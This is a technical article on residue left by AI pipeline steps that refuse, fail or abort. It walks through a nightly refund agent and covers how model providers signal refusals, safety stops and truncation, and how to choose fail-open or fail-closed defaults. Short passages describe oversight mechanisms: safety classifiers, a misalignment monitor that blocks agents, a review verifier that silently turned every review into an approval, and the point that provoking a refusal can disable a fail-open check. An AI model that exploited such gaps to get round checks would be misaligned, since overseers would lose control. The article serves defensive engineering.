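# Stale state left behind when an AI pipeline refuses or aborts

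## What a stopped step leaves behind

An AI pipeline is a chain of steps in which one program acts on what another has written, and a language model does part of the work. Sometimes the model's step stops early because the model declines, the connection drops, or an operator kills the run. Stale state, or residue, is anything left in place by a stopped or earlier run that a later component can still act on. If it causes damage, this tends to happen hours after the stop, when a component that is working correctly acts on the residue.

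### A refund run that stops at item 30

Suppose that every night a shop's agent (a language model that picks actions, plus the software that carries them out) reviews 100 refund requests of $50 each and writes its verdicts to a file called decisions.json. At 02:00 a separate payment job reads the file and pays every request marked as approved. This is a decision file, meaning a stored verdict, such as "approve" or "block", that another component reads and acts on. Monday's run approves 80 requests, and the job pays out $4,000. On Tuesday the model refuses to continue after request 30. The result at 02:00 depends mostly on when the agent writes to the file, which few designers would think of as a safety question.

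Suppose the review step writes its verdicts to a file once, after all 100 reviews. If Tuesday's run stops before then, Monday's file is still on disk, and the job pays Monday's 80 customers a second time. That loses $4,000, and Tuesday's customers get nothing. If the file lists verdicts by position in the queue instead of by request number, the job applies Monday's verdicts to Tuesday's requests. Assume that 80 of Tuesday's requests also deserved approval and that the two nights' verdicts are unrelated. Then about 16 people get money they should not have, about 16 others miss out, and the total is $4,000, the same as it would be with the correct verdicts.

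Suppose instead that the agent empties the file at the start and adds each verdict as it goes. At 02:00 the file holds 30 verdicts, and 70 requests have none. What happens to those 70 depends on the payment job's default. If the job fails open, meaning that it goes ahead when a check gives no valid answer, it pays out $3,500 without review. If it fails closed, meaning that it holds the payments, 70 customers have to wait. Often nobody has chosen between the two, and the default follows from how the loop was written. A job that loops over the requests and skips the ones marked "block" fails open, while a job that loops over the entries marked "approve" fails closed.

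The agent may instead pay each refund as it approves it, without writing a file. At Monday's approval rate, it has paid 24 of the first 30 requests, $1,200 in total, by the time the model refuses. Nothing on disk is misleading, but if someone restarts the run from item 1, those 24 customers get a second refund unless the payment service recognises the repeat. If the run stopped after the agent sent a payment request but before it got a reply, nobody can tell from the agent's side whether that customer has the money.

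### Five kinds of residue

Monday's file is an earlier output that was complete, valid, and correct on the day the agent wrote it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between sessions, lists a failure mode that fits this case well, in which authority that an agent has already used up becomes available again. Here, that authority is the 80 approvals, which were used on Monday and then reappeared.

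The file with 30 verdicts is a partial output. Partial outputs are most awkward when they are mixed with old results. If an agent edits yesterday's file in place and stops after item 30, the file will contain 30 new verdicts followed by 70 old ones, and a check for 100 verdicts will pass it.

A cached answer is a stored reply that a program reuses to save time or money. If the refund agent stores every verdict under the text of the request, including refusals, it will repeat a refusal on later nights even after someone has fixed the cause. Caches outside the pipeline can do this too. AI Engineer's *Agent Harnesses*, a guide from a conference series for developers, notes that the payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request to execute under a given key, even if that result is a failure.

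Refunds already paid are external effects, and ordinary cleanup does not work on them. *Always-On Agents* points out that such effects often have no literal undo, because they sit in systems the agent does not own. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget, so the workflow aborts and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable and stays booked. They use "residue" only for an effect that survives an aborted workflow, which is narrower than the sense above.

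A stopped step can also leave work or permissions active. The 02:00 timer is a standing instruction to pay, and a refusal at item 30 does not cancel it. Helper processes can keep running after the program that started them stops. AI Engineer cites a warning in Microsoft's Azure documentation that terminating an orchestration (the program that coordinates a set of tasks) does not terminate the tasks under it. Approvals can also remain in force after the reasons for them no longer hold. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid, whose vendor is then added to a blocklist. The agent's call has not changed, so the update can still go through unless something ties the approval to the facts it was based on.

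### How a step can end

A step completes when it has done all its work and stored the result. It refuses when the model, or a safety classifier around the model, declines to do the work. It fails when it runs into an error of its own, such as input it cannot read. It aborts when a user, a timeout, a crash or a supervising program ends it from outside. Its outcome is unknown when the caller cannot tell whether an action it requested took place.

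Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the Agent2Agent protocol that agents use to hand each other tasks, lists completed, failed, canceled and rejected as final states. A companion page, Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, defines "rejected" to cover an agent that "can't or won't proceed", either when the task is created or later. The timing matters because a refusal at creation leaves at most state from earlier runs, while a refusal partway through, such as at item 30, can also leave state from the current run.

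A run's final status is a poor guide to how much work it completed. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure deployment environments, limits on steps or time cut off 226 of 952 graded episodes. Replay showed that 123 of those 226 had solved the task. A supervisor that assumed a cut-off episode had done nothing would have been wrong about more than half of them, and in a pipeline with real payments it would have ordered the work again.

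Refusals are a small share of stops, at least in one benchmark. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, lost 36 of 1,345 trials before grading. Two stopped because the model refused to continue, and the other 34 because of the surrounding software, for instance start-up errors and lost model sessions. The ratio may be different for a shop's refund queue, but a design that handles only refusals would miss most of the stops in this benchmark.

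The unknown outcome needs more care than the others because it describes only what the caller knows, while the refund itself either went out or didn't. Trofimov and Novikov's model separates events in the world from what the runtime (the software that runs the agent) has observed, and "unknown" can appear only among the observations. If the runtime has to act anyway, resending the payment may pay the customer twice, and treating it as successful may leave the customer with nothing. The runtime may also try to reverse a payment that never happened. The same uncertainty arises in databases, but there the participants run a recovery protocol that resolves it. An outside payment service runs no such protocol for its callers, so the uncertainty lasts until the service provides some way to resolve it, such as a status query.

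### Why nothing looks wrong at 02:00

The payment job can run as long as decisions.json exists, is well-formed enough for a program to parse, and contains approvals. Monday's file still meets these conditions on Tuesday. A sanity check on the total would not help either, because 80 approvals is an ordinary number and nothing in the file shows which night it came from.

Partial files are a little more likely to be noticed. A JSON file that breaks off in the middle of a record will not parse, which exposes the problem. But if the agent rewrites the whole file after every verdict, or puts one record on each line, it leaves a readable file with 30 entries, which could also be the complete output of a quiet night.

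Programmers had this problem long before language models. *Make* is a tool that builds files from other files and uses time stamts to decide which ones need rebuilding. According to its GNU manual, when a build step fails halfway, the target file is usually corrupt, but its time stamp marks it as up to date, so the next run doesn't rebuild it. To stay compatible with older practice, *make* deletes such files only if the user asks it to. Even then, a program that *make* has called may crash and leave what GNU calls an "up-to-date but corrupt target file". A recent time stamp on decisions.json is weak evidence for the same reason, since it records only when the file was last changed, and writing the 30th verdict changed it.

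Stricter checking of form also has limits. In *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, Vanlightly observes that results can be structurally correct and pass validation while their content is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to how the work is divided. The agent emits a well-formed operation, the tool sends it, the backend reports success, and the workflow releases the next task, but each of these signals shows only local progress. The refund pipeline has the same gap, because no component was responsible for checking that Tuesday's review had finished. The scheduler started on time, the disk kept its existing contents, and the payment job read a valid file.

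Most remedies put that missing link in somewhere, or limit the harm when it is absent. Engineers have short names for them.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | To remove a standing permission or instruction, so that nothing acts until a new and complete decision exists | Deleting Monday's file before Tuesday's review begins |
| Run ID | A number or name unique to one run, stored with its outputs so that a reader can tell which run made them | A label for Tuesday's run inside decisions.json |
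| Lease | A permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it | Approvals that expire at 03:00 on the night of issue |
| Fence | A check at the place where an effect lands that rejects requests from a stopped or replaced run | The payment service turns away Tuesday's first attempt once a second has begun |
| Idempotent | Having the same effect whether an operation runs once or several times | Two requests for one refund move $50, not $100 |
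| Compensation | A new action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one | Recovering a refund that went out twice |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of a run's progress from which it can restart | A record that items 1 to 30 are done |

### How often the chance arises

Suppose a company runs its pipeline 1,000 times a day and 0.5% of those runs stop early. Later components then have five chances a day to act on stale state, or about 1,800 a year.

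*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reports that 24 of 4,644 jobs were interrupted during a run of less than a day, which is close to the 0.5%. Eight of the 24 left no row in the results, so a count based only on outputs would have missed a third of the interruptions. The evaluators could count those eight only because they had kept a list of the jobs they had started.

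Other figures are higher. *AOS-Bench* lost 2.7% of its trials, which would be 27 a day at 1,000 runs a day. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on the monitoring company's customer data, found errors in 5% of model calls in February 2026 and 2% in March, many of them because the caller had exceeded a rate limit. Retries will fix many of these errors, but the rates are per call, and a run makes many calls. If errors were independent, a review of 100 requests with one call each would have an 87% chance of at least one error at the 2% rate. The actual chance is lower because errors cluster. Whether a run that hits an error can finish then depends almost entirely on the retry logic.

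*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) offers a rough guide to how often leftover state leads to an accident. Where the recorded state confirmed that an agent had partly carried out its task, about one in four continuations left a violation of the task behind. That rate covers agents resuming their own work, so it does not transfer directly to a payment job reading an old file, where the rate could well be near 100% if nothing checks the date.

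At the same 0.5% rate, a single nightly pipeline would stop roughly twice a year. A 30-night pilot would have an 86% chance of running without a stop.

### The name in software security, and what a model adds

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists this fault as CWE-459, incomplete cleanup, which it defines as a failure to remove temporary or supporting resources after use. According to the entry's notes, the flaw can result from unhandled errors or early termination, and the missing cleanup step may have been left out or may have been impossible. A narrower entry under it, CWE-460, improper cleanup on thrown exception, covers a program that does not restore its state, or restores it wrongly, when an exception (an error signal that breaks the normal order of steps) interrupts it. MITRE's example is a few lines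 of Java in which an error can leave a lock closed permanently.

Files have been left behind after both refusals and aborts. Lenart (2023), in *CVE-2023-41835*, reported that Apache Struts, a web application framework, kept uploaded files on disk even when it had denied the request that carried them. GitLab's *CVE-2023-41835* (2023) classifies this as incomplete cleanup. *CVE-2026-5038 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how multer, a library for handling uploads, left partial files behind when an upload aborted. In both cases, the concern was that the disk would fill up. A leftover decision file takes almost no space, but it does harm when something reads it.

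Cleanup is harder to write when a step calls a model. MITRE rates static analysis, in which a tool inspects source code without running it, as highly effective at finding both weaknesses. That is plausible for exceptions, because a tool can follow the path a thrown exception takes through the code, but a tool often can't follow a refusal this way. Depending on how the provider signals the refusal, the call to the model may succeed and return an explanation where verdict 31 should be. No cleanup code runs in that case, because no exception was thrown.

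The pipeline's author can't list the reasons in advance either. Item 31 might be a complaint that quotes a threat or describes an injury in detail, and the model or its classifier stops there. The reasons can also change while the pipeline stays the same. Datadog says that a change of model can change failure rates with no obvious change in the code. Refusals also tend to repeat. A dropped connection usually clears up by the next night, but a refusal over the wording of item 31 will probably recur for as long as the item is in the queue. If it stays there from Tuesday to Friday, and the agent writes its file only at the end, the job pays Monday's refunds four more times, for a total of $16,000.

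## Recognising that a step has refused, failed or been cut off

When the refund agent reaches item 31, its program sends the customer's complaint to a model provider. Every reply has an HTTP status code, which is 200 if the server handled the request and 400 or above if there was an error. A separate field inside the reply gives the reason the model stopped writing. Ordinary web monitoring counts only status codes, so it misses the many refusals that arrive with a 200.

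### A refusal that counts as a success

Anthropic's recent Claude models have safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of November 2026, a request that a classifier declines gets a normal response with status 200 and a stop_reason of "refusal". If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the content is an empty list. A dashboard would show Tuesday's run as 31 calls and 31 successes. Anthropic's library doesn't raise an exception either.

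Another field, stop_details, names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and adds a human-readable explanation. Neither is reliable to branch on, because the category is null when a refusal fits no named area and the wording of the explanation can change. Anthropic tells developers to test for the refusal itself. It also recommends logging one event for each refusal and one for each response supplied by a substitute model, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts.

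One category of refusal could stop a refund pipeline regardless of what customers write. The classifiers decline requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and a common trigger is a field called "reasoning" or "trace" in the JSON that the model has to fill in. A designer might well add such a field to make decisions.json easy to audit. Since the field is in the prompt, it could stop all 100 reviews. Anthropic recommends no substitute model for this category, so the fix is to change the prompt to ask for a short explanation of the verdict.

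A program's default branch determines what it does with an empty reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values of stop_reason. Its fullest sample handler has separate branches for five of them, including "refusal". It handles "end_turn" (the value for a natural finish) and any unrecognised value together, returning the first piece of text or an empty string. A shorter sample, for agents that use tools, treats every reason except a tool request as the final response, so a refusal would be returned as the agent's answer. These defaults are good enough for a demonstration, but a payment pipeline needs to accept a response as final only when its stop reason marks a normal finish.

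### Refusals that look like answers

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the classifier's refusal from two other kinds. If the input fails a validation or copyright check, the API returns a 400 error, which the library raises as an exception, so this kind is the easiest to notice. Resending the same input is unlikely to help. The model itself may also decline in ordinary prose, such as "I'm not able to assess this complaint." The status is then 200, the stop reason is usually "end_turn", and no field marks the reply as a refusal.

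A program can reliably detect a refusal in prose only by checking whether the verdict is missing. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" will catch some refusals, but also proper verdicts such as "I can't approve this refund because the customer wore the shoes". It is safer to require every verdict to include a request number and one of a few exact values, and to treat everything else as no verdict.

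The permitted values should include one for declining. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to a feature that forces a model's output into a fixed JSON format, warns that a model will always try to fit the format and may invent content when the input doesn't suit the format. If the only options are "approve" and "block", a model that would otherwise decline to judge a violent complaint may pick one anyway, and the file will contain a verdict that isn't based on any judgement. A third value, "declined", lets the model decline in a form the program can recognise.

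The program can make the same mistake after a clear refusal. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tool for testing models, treats a refusal as ordinary output by default. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the test item then usually scores zero, as if the model had tried it and got it wrong. The equivalent in the shop is recording "block" for item 31, which costs a customer $50 because a classifier flagged the wording of a complaint. Inspect has an option to raise an error on refusal, but UK AISI notes that agent code that catches every exception around its model calls can suppress that error too.

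### Batches and hosted agents

A nightly review suits a batch, in which the program submits all 100 requests together and collects the results later. In Anthropic's batches, a refused item comes back with the result type "succeeded", and the refusal shows only in the stop reason inside it. Batches can't switch automatically to a substitute model, so the program has to collect the refused items and resubmit them itself.

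In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent and the customer's program follows a stream of events. When the agent stops, the session goes idle and the event includes a reason. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists "end_turn" as the reason both when the agent has finished and when the user has interrupted it. Anthropic says a refused turn can also carry "end_turn", and tells developers to treat a turn as refused if either the stop reason or stop_details indicates a refusal. But stop_details can be null on a refused turn. The guidance doesn't rule out a refused turn with "end_turn" as the reason and a null stop_details, which would look just like a finished one.

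Apache Airflow, a widely used scheduler for data pipelines, has code that would let such a turn through. As of late November 2026, its *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic* reports success for an ordinary session if the latest idle reason is "end_turn", without reading stop_details. For batches, it counts cancelled, errored, expired and succeeded requests. The code implies that a batch with one refusal among 100 requests would be counted as 100 succeeded, and that even the strict setting, which raises an error if any request has failed, would do nothing. A later step could still catch the refusal by reading each result. Airflow can also base success on a stated outcome, and then only the result "satisfied" counts, which suits a payment pipeline better.

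Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, attaches a stop reason to both successful and error results. On an error result, the stop reason comes from the last message before the error. A run that hits its turn limit can therefore end with an error result whose stop reason is "end_turn", so the program has to check the result type before it reads the stop reason.

### When the refusal comes in mid-stream

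Many programs stream the answer, receiving it in pieces as the model writes. In Anthropic's streams, the stop reason is null in the opening event and is set only in a later one, after the text. A program that acts on each piece as it arrives therefore acts before the stop reason shows how the answer ended.

Suppose the agent asks for ten verdicts in one call and the model streams one per line. A classifier stops the response after the fourth line, leaving the program with four readable verdicts. Anthropic says to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it, even though it charges for the text already streamed. Discarding the output makes sense because the program can't determine whether the fourth line was finished. "Request 34: approve" might have continued with "once the customer returns the item".

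A stream can also break off without giving a stop reason. Wu Long's *When Your Agent's Tool Call Vanishes Mid-Stream* describes a bug report about an agent program called OpenClaw. The connection dropped while the model was writing a tool call, a structured request for the program to run a function such as issuing a refund. The session recorded no clear failure, and the agent then either assumed the work was done or tried again. This is one blogger's account of one bug, but the mechanism is plausible because a program that reports failure only after receiving an error message will report nothing if the connection drops before the message arrives.

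### When another model takes over

A Claude model that refuses a request will usually refuse it again, but a different Claude model will often answer it. If the developer turns on a setting called fallbacks, Anthropic's servers send the refused request to another model within the same call. Only a classifier's refusal triggers this, and the servers return rate limit and server errors to the caller unchanged. The caller still gets a refusal if every substitute declines or the next one is overloaded, so a program with fallbacks on has to check the stop reason.

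If the program isn't streaming, the response omits the first model's partial output, and the substitute model answers without receiving it. If the program is streaming, the text already sent remains part of the answer, a block of type "fallback" marks the switch, and the substitute continues from the partial text. This is an exception to the rule about discarding partial output, and it applies only if the substitute finishes.

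Tool calls make the switch riskier. Suppose the first model streams the sentence "Request 31 qualifies" and a call to the shop's refund function before the classifier stops it. The substitute receives only the text, so it may well make the same call again. If the program runs each tool call as soon as its block closes, the customer can be refunded twice and get $100. A closed block may also contain an incomplete call, because the servers close whatever block is open when the refusal comes.

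The program also has to edit the conversation before it sends the next turn. Anthropic tells developers to keep the text, leave the fallback marker exactly where it was, and keep everything after the last marker. Before that marker, they should drop thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning, and calls to tools that their own program was supposed to run. They should also drop calls to tools that run on Anthropic's servers if the result is missing.

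Dropping the refund call is harmless unless the program has already run it, in which case the conversation loses its record of a real payment. The simplest protection is to run no tool call until the response has ended and the program has checked the stop reason. A nightly job could avoid streaming, since nobody is watching the text appear. Anthropic's Python library requires streaming when the output limit is above about 21,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but a refund verdict needs far fewer.

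A switch also changes which model made the decision. In a stream, the opening event may name the model the program requested even though a substitute finished the answer, so the program should take the name from the fallback marker or the usage record. A shop that has tested its refund policy on only one model will want to store the name of the model that finished the answer with each verdict. It can also list up to three substitutes of its own instead of accepting Anthropic's choice.

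The setting applies only to the request that includes it. If an error handler resends item 31 without it, or a helper agent makes its own model calls without it, those requests have no substitute. Anthropic warns against controlling the setting through a shared flag, because the flag can stop matching the requests and leave one unprotected without any sign of a problem.

### Answers cut off at a limit

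Developers set a maximum length for each response. If the model reaches it, the API returns status 200 and the stop reason "max_tokens". The last block may then be an incomplete tool call, and Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher limit.

A program should never repair such a call. Suppose the model was writing a call to refund request 3107 and hit the limit after "310". A parser that closes the open brackets would produce a valid call to refund request 310, which belongs to someone else. The same caution applies to "model_context_window_exceeded", which means the conversation and the answer together have filled all the space the model has.

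Some stop reasons mean the work is still in progress. "tool_use" means the program needs to run a tool before the model can continue. "pause_turn" means a series of searches or other tool calls on Anthropic's servers has reached its limit, ten rounds by default, and the program should send the response back so the model can continue. Either response may contain text that reads like a conclusion.

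Even a response that ends with "end_turn" may contain no verdict. Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens with that stop reason, usually just after receiving a tool result. In the refund pipeline, this might happen after the agent looks up the order for item 31 but before it reaches a verdict.

### What the refusal itself leaves behind

A program that uses Anthropic's basic interface sends the whole conversation with each request, so the complaint from item 31 stays in the history unless the program removes it. Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset leads to further refusals. If the agent reviews all 100 items in one conversation, the request for item 32 still includes the complaint, and the classifier declines again. One complaint can leave 70 items without a verdict, and someone counting refusals could wrongly conclude that 70 customers were troublesome.

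The developer can delete or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the history. Anthropic's sample code clears it, which is fine for a chat. But if an agent is paying refunds, the history may be the only record of whom it has paid, and clearing it could make the agent start again from item 1. A separate conversation for each request avoids both problems, as long as the program keeps its list of finished items somewhere else.

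After a switch to a substitute model, Anthropic's servers also record which model served the conversation and send its later requests straight to that model for about an hour. They identify the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its opening part. If the agent is using one long conversation and item 31 triggers a switch at 01:10, the substitute may also judge items 32 to 100. A single refusal could therefore change the model behind 70 of the night's verdicts.

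These later responses contain no fallback marker, because no model declined anything on those turns. The usage record shows the substitution, with an entry for the substitute and none for the model that the program requested. The routing is not guaranteed, and Anthropic warns that requests may go back to the original model at any time, so the two models could alternate within one decision file.

If the developer makes the switch with Anthropic's client library, the library stores the choice in an object inside the program, and every request that shares the object goes to the substitute. The library is designed for one object per conversation. If a program used a single object for the whole night, one refusal would move every later customer to the substitute.

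### How OpenAI and Google signal a stop

OpenAI reports some safety stops inside a response and others as errors. When the model refuses, the message contains an item of type "refusal" or, in the older Chat Completions interface, a field with that name. A program needs to check both for a refusal and for the reason the output ended, as OpenAI's sample code does. When a content filter interrupts the model, OpenAI gives "content_filter" as the reason the response is incomplete, and any JSON in it may be partial.

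A response that reaches its length limit is also marked "incomplete", with the reason "max_output_tokens", and may contain no answer at all. In *Responses API*, a February 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that models that spent their whole token allowance on reasoning returned no message, only an empty text field. A program that reads only the text would get the same empty result as from Anthropic's empty refusal, even though a higher limit might fix this one.

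Other safety stops at OpenAI do raise errors. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code "cyber_policy", which can arrive in the middle of a stream. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions as it works. If the system blocks a conversation, the program gets a 403 error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". Its type is "invalid_request_error", so software that sorts errors by type would group it with errors caused by malformed input.

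OpenAI tells developers not to retry a conversation that this system has blocked. It also warns that the agent may have finished an action before the block, and that the block undoes nothing. The accompanying alert has a request_paused field, but a value of "true" means only that OpenAI registered the block and does not confirm that the agent stopped. The refund program would have to check its own payment records to find out what had happened.

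Safety checks can also delay a response. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a stream while it runs further checks, and if they fail, no text appears. Anthropic's streams also start later when a substitute takes over, because the first event isn't sent until the substitute begins. A program with a short timeout may disconnect just before a refusal arrives, and the log will show an abort.

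OpenAI's guidance for hosted agents is close to what a payment pipeline needs. OpenAI states that neither an idle session nor a closed stream proves success. Its sample code returns normally only after an event reports that the main agent's turn has completed, and raises an error if the stream closes first. A completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool worked, so an agent could finish its review even though one of its refund calls had failed. Cancelled responses also need care because they can contain partial output. OpenAI shows one that includes the opening lines of a poem, in a message marked "in_progress".

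Google's signals are more like Anthropic's. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists the values of the finishReason field, including STOP for a natural end, MAX_TOKENS for the length limit, MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL for an invalid tool call, and SAFETY, BLOCKLIST and PROHIBITED_CONTENT for various filters. If the field is empty, the model has not stopped yet. According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, blocked requests return status 200.

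When Google blocks the prompt itself, the response contains no answers and therefore no finishReason. Google's *Method* puts the reason in a separate field, promptFeedback. A program that checks each answer in a loop would find nothing to check and move on to item 32 without detecting the block.

Providers also add new finish reasons. Gemini 4 models can return CONTINUATION, which means the output has reached the limit for a single request (65,536 tokens with streaming, 32,768 without) but is not finished. Google's library requests the rest automatically, but a program that calls the API directly must request it. Code written for earlier Gemini models would accept the unfinished output as complete if it rejects only a fixed list of bad finish reasons.

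### From signal to status

The safe design is therefore to list the signals that count as completion and treat everything else as incomplete. Strands Agents, a framework that works with several providers, merges their signals into one set. Its *StopReason* defines eleven named values but also allows any other text, so a program built on it has to decide what to do with an unnamed value. Apache Airflow handles this well in another part of the same file. Its later code treats anything other than an error or a timeout as success, so a check before it rejects any status that is not on a list of three.

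The table below uses the kinds of ending from the previous section, plus "running" for a step that has not ended. The program first checks for errors and safety stops, including stop_details in a hosted session, and then for a natural end. It accepts a natural end only if the reply has the right request number and a permitted verdict.

| Signal | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Status of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
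| Natural end with "approve" or "block" | end_turn | completed, with no refusal item | STOP | Complete |
| Natural end with "declined" | end_turn | completed | STOP | Refused |
| Natural end with no valid verdict | end_turn | completed | STOP | Failed |
| Safety stop | refusal | refusal item, content_filter, cyber_policy, misalignment_policy_violation | promptFeedback, SAFETY, BLOCKLIST, PROHIBITED_CONTENT | Refused |
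| Length limit | max_tokens, model_context_window_exceeded | max_output_tokens | MAX_TOKENS | Failed |
| More work to do | tool_use, pause_turn | function call | function call, CONTINUATION | Running |
| Other error, after any retries | HTTP 400 or above | HTTP 400 or above | HTTP 400 or above | Failed |
| Stop by a user or a budget | interrupt, budget_reached | cancelled | the program's own record | Aborted |
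| Timeout or broken connection | no stop_reason | no final event | no finishReason | Aborted, or unknown outcome if the step could have paid |
| Anything else | any other value | any other value | any other value | Failed, with an alert |

A prose refusal goes in the "failed" row because the program can't reliably distinguish it from a confused answer. This does little harm, since neither produces a verdict and a person can read the text later. An interrupted session can also report "end_turn", so the program should record its own interrupts rather than infer them from the event. The run is complete only if each of the 100 request numbers has exactly one step with the status "complete".

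On Tuesday, items 1 to 30 each end naturally with a valid verdict, so their steps are complete. Item 31 comes back with status 200, an empty content list and the stop reason "refusal". The program marks it as refused and sends item 32 in a new conversation that leaves out the complaint. If the remaining 69 reviews go through, the night ends with 99 verdicts and one refusal, so the run is not complete.

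If fallbacks are on, a substitute model might approve item 31. The program then records the approval under the substitute's name, and the run can reach 100. If the substitute also declines, item 31 stays refused. That status needs to be on disk when the payment job runs at 02:00, and the job needs a rule for requests with no verdict.

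## Choosing between failing open and failing closed

At 02:00 the payment job may find 99 verdicts and one refusal, or 30 verdicts and 70 gaps. Either way, it needs a rule for requests that nobody has judged. The usual rule in computer security is fail-safe defaults, which means starting from no access and specifying the conditions that permit it. E. Glaser suggested this in 1965, and Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

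They argue that a mistake in a list of permitted people usually keeps out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a list of banned people usually lets in someone who should have been stopped, and it can go unnoticed for a long time. A payment job that pays only the entries marked "approve" follows the principle.

### A check that removes objections

The principle is harder to apply when one check reviews another. In the code review tool trusty-review, one model looks for problems in a proposed change. A second, cheaper model then tries to confirm or refute each objection, because the first raises too many speculative ones.

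According to comments in docs.rs' *trusty-review 0.2.0*, an earlier system called code-intelligence had the same design and broke down in production. The profile it used to reach the verifier model was no longer active, so every call failed. The program counted each failure as an objection "refuted", so every review became an approval, with no visible sign that the reviewer had stopped working.

The comments in trusty-review give a reason for counting errors this way. They describe "refuted" as the conservative reading of an unclear reply, because an objection that nobody could verify shouldn't block a change. That makes sense if the main worry is false alarms, but it defeats the purpose of a safety check, where the change should wait if either the reviewer or the verifier gives no answer. To make it wait, the reviewer's question, "is something wrong with this change?", has to default to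 yes, and the verifier's question, "is this objection mistaken?", has to default to no.

The shop could make this mistake too. Suppose it adds a second model to reconsider each blocked refund, because 20 customers a night don't get their money. If that model is offline and the program treats each error as "block overturned", the job pays all 100 requests, or $5,000 instead of $4,000.

Version 0.2.0 of trusty-review tests the verifier at startup and refuses to run live if the model is unavailable. It also logs a distinct error if the model breaks later, but the log entry doesn't change the verdict, and a review with no confirmed objections can still fall back to approval. The collapse then happened again for a different reason. According to docs.rs' *trusty-review 0.3.3*, a 16-token limit cut off all the verifier's replies, so the program couldn't parse them and every review became an approval.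 A startup test for model availability doesn't catch this, because the model was running.

Version 0.3.3 distinguishes a real refutation from a broken reply. If the verifier confirms any objection, the reviewer's verdict stands. If it refutes at least one objection and confirms none, the review falls back to approval unless other findings support a stricter verdict. If every reply is unreadable or shows that the model is broken, the reviewer's verdict stands.

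The code still has two gaps. It counts a temporary error as a real refutation, so a short outage could turn blocks into approvals. One real refutation is also enough to trigger the fallback. If the verifier refutes one of five objections and the other four replies are cut off, the program discards all five. A missing verifier is safer here than a broken one, because the program leaves the reviewer's verdict alone when no verifier is connected.

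### When holding is the dangerous choice

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle assumes that "no access" is a safe state. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* that this was true in 1975 because the systems they had in mind gave out information, and someone denied information is no worse off than before. The assumption fails when software controls physical things.

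One of Massacci's examples is a heating system in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta that lost its internet connection during an attack and kept rebooting to restore it until the heating went off. Another is the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots couldn't take control back from software acting on faulty sensors. Massacci doesn't offer a replacement rule, and notes that a US government catalogue of security measures requires organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed without telling them how.

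Failing closed can cause harm even in AI pipelines that control no machinery. Suppose a bank's agent freezes cards that look stolen, and a second model checks each freeze before it takes effect. If the second model refuses to do the check and the program delays the freeze, the thief keeps spending. Designers therefore need to work out who loses what during the delay before they can tell whether failing closed is safer.

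### A rule with numbers

Let q be the chance that an unreviewed action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and D the loss from delaying a harmless action. The expected loss is qL if the pipeline lets the action through and (1 − q)D if it holds the action. The pipeline should hold the action if qL is greater than (1 − q)D.

Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices, 2% of unreviewed invoices are fraudulent, each fraud loses $500, and each delay to a genuine invoice costs $5. Letting an unreviewed invoice through then costs $10 on average and holding it costs $4.90, so the pipeline should hold it. The break-even value of q is D/(L + D), which is just under 1% here. The table applies the rule to this case and five others, all with made-up figures.

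| Action without a valid check | q | L | D | Cost of letting it through | Cost of holding it | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier's invoice | 2% | $500 | $5 | $10.00 | $4.90 | Hold |
| Pay a refund | 20% | $50 | $5 | $10.00 | $4.00 | Hold |
| Pay an invoice where fraud is rarer | 0.5% | $500 | $5 | $2.50 | $4.98 | Let through |
| Pay one of those invoices after the model refused to review it | 10% | $500 | $5 | $50.00 | $4.50 | Hold |
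| Freeze a card that looks stolen | 10% | $20 | $300 | $2.00 | $270.00 | Let through |
| Show a web page to a visitor who may be a bot | 30% | $0.01 | $1 | $0.003 | $0.70 | Let through |

Paying all 70 of Tuesday's unreviewed refunds would cost the shop about $700 in wrong payments, while holding them would cost about $280 in delays. Paying everyone would be cheaper only if the shop valued a delay at more than $12.50 per customer, which seems high for a refund that arrives a day late.

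The fourth row matters because q should be the rate among actions whose check failed, which may be much higher than the overall rate. A model may refuse to review an invoice because something in it looks wrong. Anyone who can provoke a refusal can disable a check that fails open. A designer who uses the overall rate of 0.5% will let refused invoices through, which is the wrong choice if they are 20 times as likely to be fraudulent as invoices overall.

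D depends on how long the hold lasts. If delaying an invoice costs $5 a day, holding it is cheaper only if someone reviews it within about two days.

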